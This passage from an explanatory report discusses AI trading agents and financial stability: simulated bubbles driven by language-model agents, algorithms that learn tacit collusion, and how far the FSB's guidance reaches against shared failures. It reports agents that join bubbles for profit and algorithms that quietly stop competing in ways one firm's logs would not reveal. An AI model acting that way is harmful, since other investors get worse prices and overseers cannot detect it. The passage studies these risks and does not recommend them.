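The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, which is the value the dividends justify. If one agent forecasts 300 and the others stay at 60, the average forecast is 100 and the price jumps to about 98. Agents that then expect the rise to continue will push the price higher.

When models traded only with copies of themselves, some kept the price near 60 and others produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Markets with a mixture of models were unpredictable, and with the same mixture the price could settle near 60 in one run and form repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents were prone to them. Advanced models that had been steady among themselves began to follow the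 trend when others did, because it earned them more.

The markets in these experiments lack much of what surrounds a deployed agent, such as human traders looking for bargains, exchanges that can pause trading, and managers who can withdraw an agent's permissions. The experiments are good evidence that sensible-looking agents can together produce a run or a bubble, but weak evidence of how often real agents would.

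### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Automated traders can also harm a market without visibly disrupting it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated algorithmic traders that had better information than the rest of the market and learned by trial and error. Competition between such traders would normally make the price soon reflect what they know. The algorithms instead learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively, so the price reflected less of their information and they earned more than they would have by competing.

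The researchers identified two causes. Under some market conditions, an algorithm learns that if it trades aggressively, others will do the same, and it will lose more later than it gains now. Under other conditions, it stops trading aggressively after a few chance losses and never tries it often enough to learn that it is profitable. The second cause resembles the excessive caution of the Q-learning programs in the fund experiment.

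Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the algorithms have no agreement and no intent. Agreement and intent matter in deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. A firm would also find the behaviour hard to detect, because a compliance officer who read one agent's log would see cautious trading that broke no rules.

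Algorithms can take a long time to learn to collude. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied algorithms that set prices for two competing sellers. They could reach high, collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they had learned to punish a price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable. That many periods would take about 35 days if the sellers changed their prices every minute, but 137 years if they changed them daily. Financial markets let algorithms repeat their interactions quickly, but market conditions also change while an algorithm is learning.

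The two studies are more relevant to specialised trading and pricing algorithms than to the language-model agents that concern the FSB most. An agent built on a language model has already been trained on other material, so it may behave differently from a program that learned everything from one simulated market.

### What the FSB offers against shared failures

A firm acting alone can do something about each of the four weaknesses the FSB identified in 2024, but part of each weakness is visible only to someone who can look across many firms.

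| Vulnerability | What one firm can do | What requires a wider view |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Arrange a second supplier or a manual process | Count the firms that rely on the same model |
| Market correlations | Cap its own agent's sales | Find out how many agents would sell on the same news |
| Cyber risks | Restrict access and repair flaws | Warn other firms about an attack and rehearse a response |
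| Poor models, data and governance | Test and monitor its own systems | Notice the same fault at several firms |

The 12 sound practices address three of these vulnerabilities directly but not market correlations, which the FSB mentions elsewhere in the June draft.

The FSB advises firms to manage supplier concentration and risks further down the supply chain. Suppose a bank rents three agents, each from a different software company, and all three are built on the same language model. The bank appears to have spread its risk, but one outage of that model would disable all three agents. The bank can discover this by recording each agent's underlying model in its inventory. Its inventory won't show that 60 other banks depend on the same model, but an authority could find this out by collecting banks' inventories in a common format.

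The advice on suppliers also covers business continuity. A firm's exit plan sets out how it would move to another supplier or manage without one. Different firms' plans can conflict with one another. If 20 banks name the same fallback supplier and that supplier has room for only five, each plan may pass an individual review, but 15 will fail if all the banks need the fallback on the same day.

On cyber risks, the FSB suggests that firms include AI-related cyber scenarios in their tests and exercises and share information with others. If the 20 banks rehearsed the same outage together, they would probably find the conflict between their plans, which they would miss by rehearsing separately.

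Supervisors could extend joint exercises to cover correlated trading. They could send the same invented news to the 20 funds, have each run its agent in a test environment, and add up the orders. They would then lower the price accordingly and repeat the exercise to see whether the agents kept selling. The funds would not have to reveal their strategies to one another. The results would go out of date as the agents changed, but they would directly measure how closely the agents' trades match, which no fund can see in its own records.

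### Whether careful firms make a safe system

The FSB states in the introduction to its June draft that "responsible AI adoption reduces the risks to financial stability" for the financial system as a whole. Knight Capital is good evidence for this. A second technician, a linked limit or a clear procedure for disconnecting the router would have spared the firm and the investors who traded at distorted prices. Every large firm that adopts such controls removes one place where a market-wide problem could start.

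Controls inside firms can also limit the damage from shared behaviour. If the 20 funds cut their agents' daily allowance from $50 million to $10 million, the largest one-day fall the agents could cause would shrink from 10% to 2%. Careful firms also keep the inventories and logs that an authority would need to find a common weakness.

Careful choices by individual firms may not make the whole market safer, because they can make firms more alike. Suppose one language model fails on one day in 1,000 and a rival fails on one day in 500. A responsible fund will choose the first. If all 20 funds in a market do, they will all fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every four years of trading. If ten funds chose the rival instead, and the two models failed independently, there would be 50% more individual failures in total, but all 20 funds would fail together on only one day in 500,000.

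Shared guidance can have a similar effect on decisions. If every fund has its agent stop buying when prices fall by 5%, each guardrail is sensible on its own, but the market loses many of its buyers at once. The depositors in the simulated bank run faced the same conflict.

The FSB's claim is therefore convincing for failures that begin inside one firm, but doubtful for those that arise because firms use similar models and triggers. Responsible adoption could still lower the overall risk if firms varied these, but they have little reason to do so. A fund that chose a less reliable model to differ from other firms would suffer the extra failures itself, while others would get most of the benefit.

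Exchanges can act for the whole market by pausing trading when prices fall steeply. Hansen and Lee note that these pauses help most when investors are following the crowd against their own interests. They help less when investors have good reasons to sell, for example because a bank really is insolvent. A pause would give the 20 funds' managers time to check what their agents were doing. But if the agents still had the same model, news and instructions when trading resumed, they could all start selling again.
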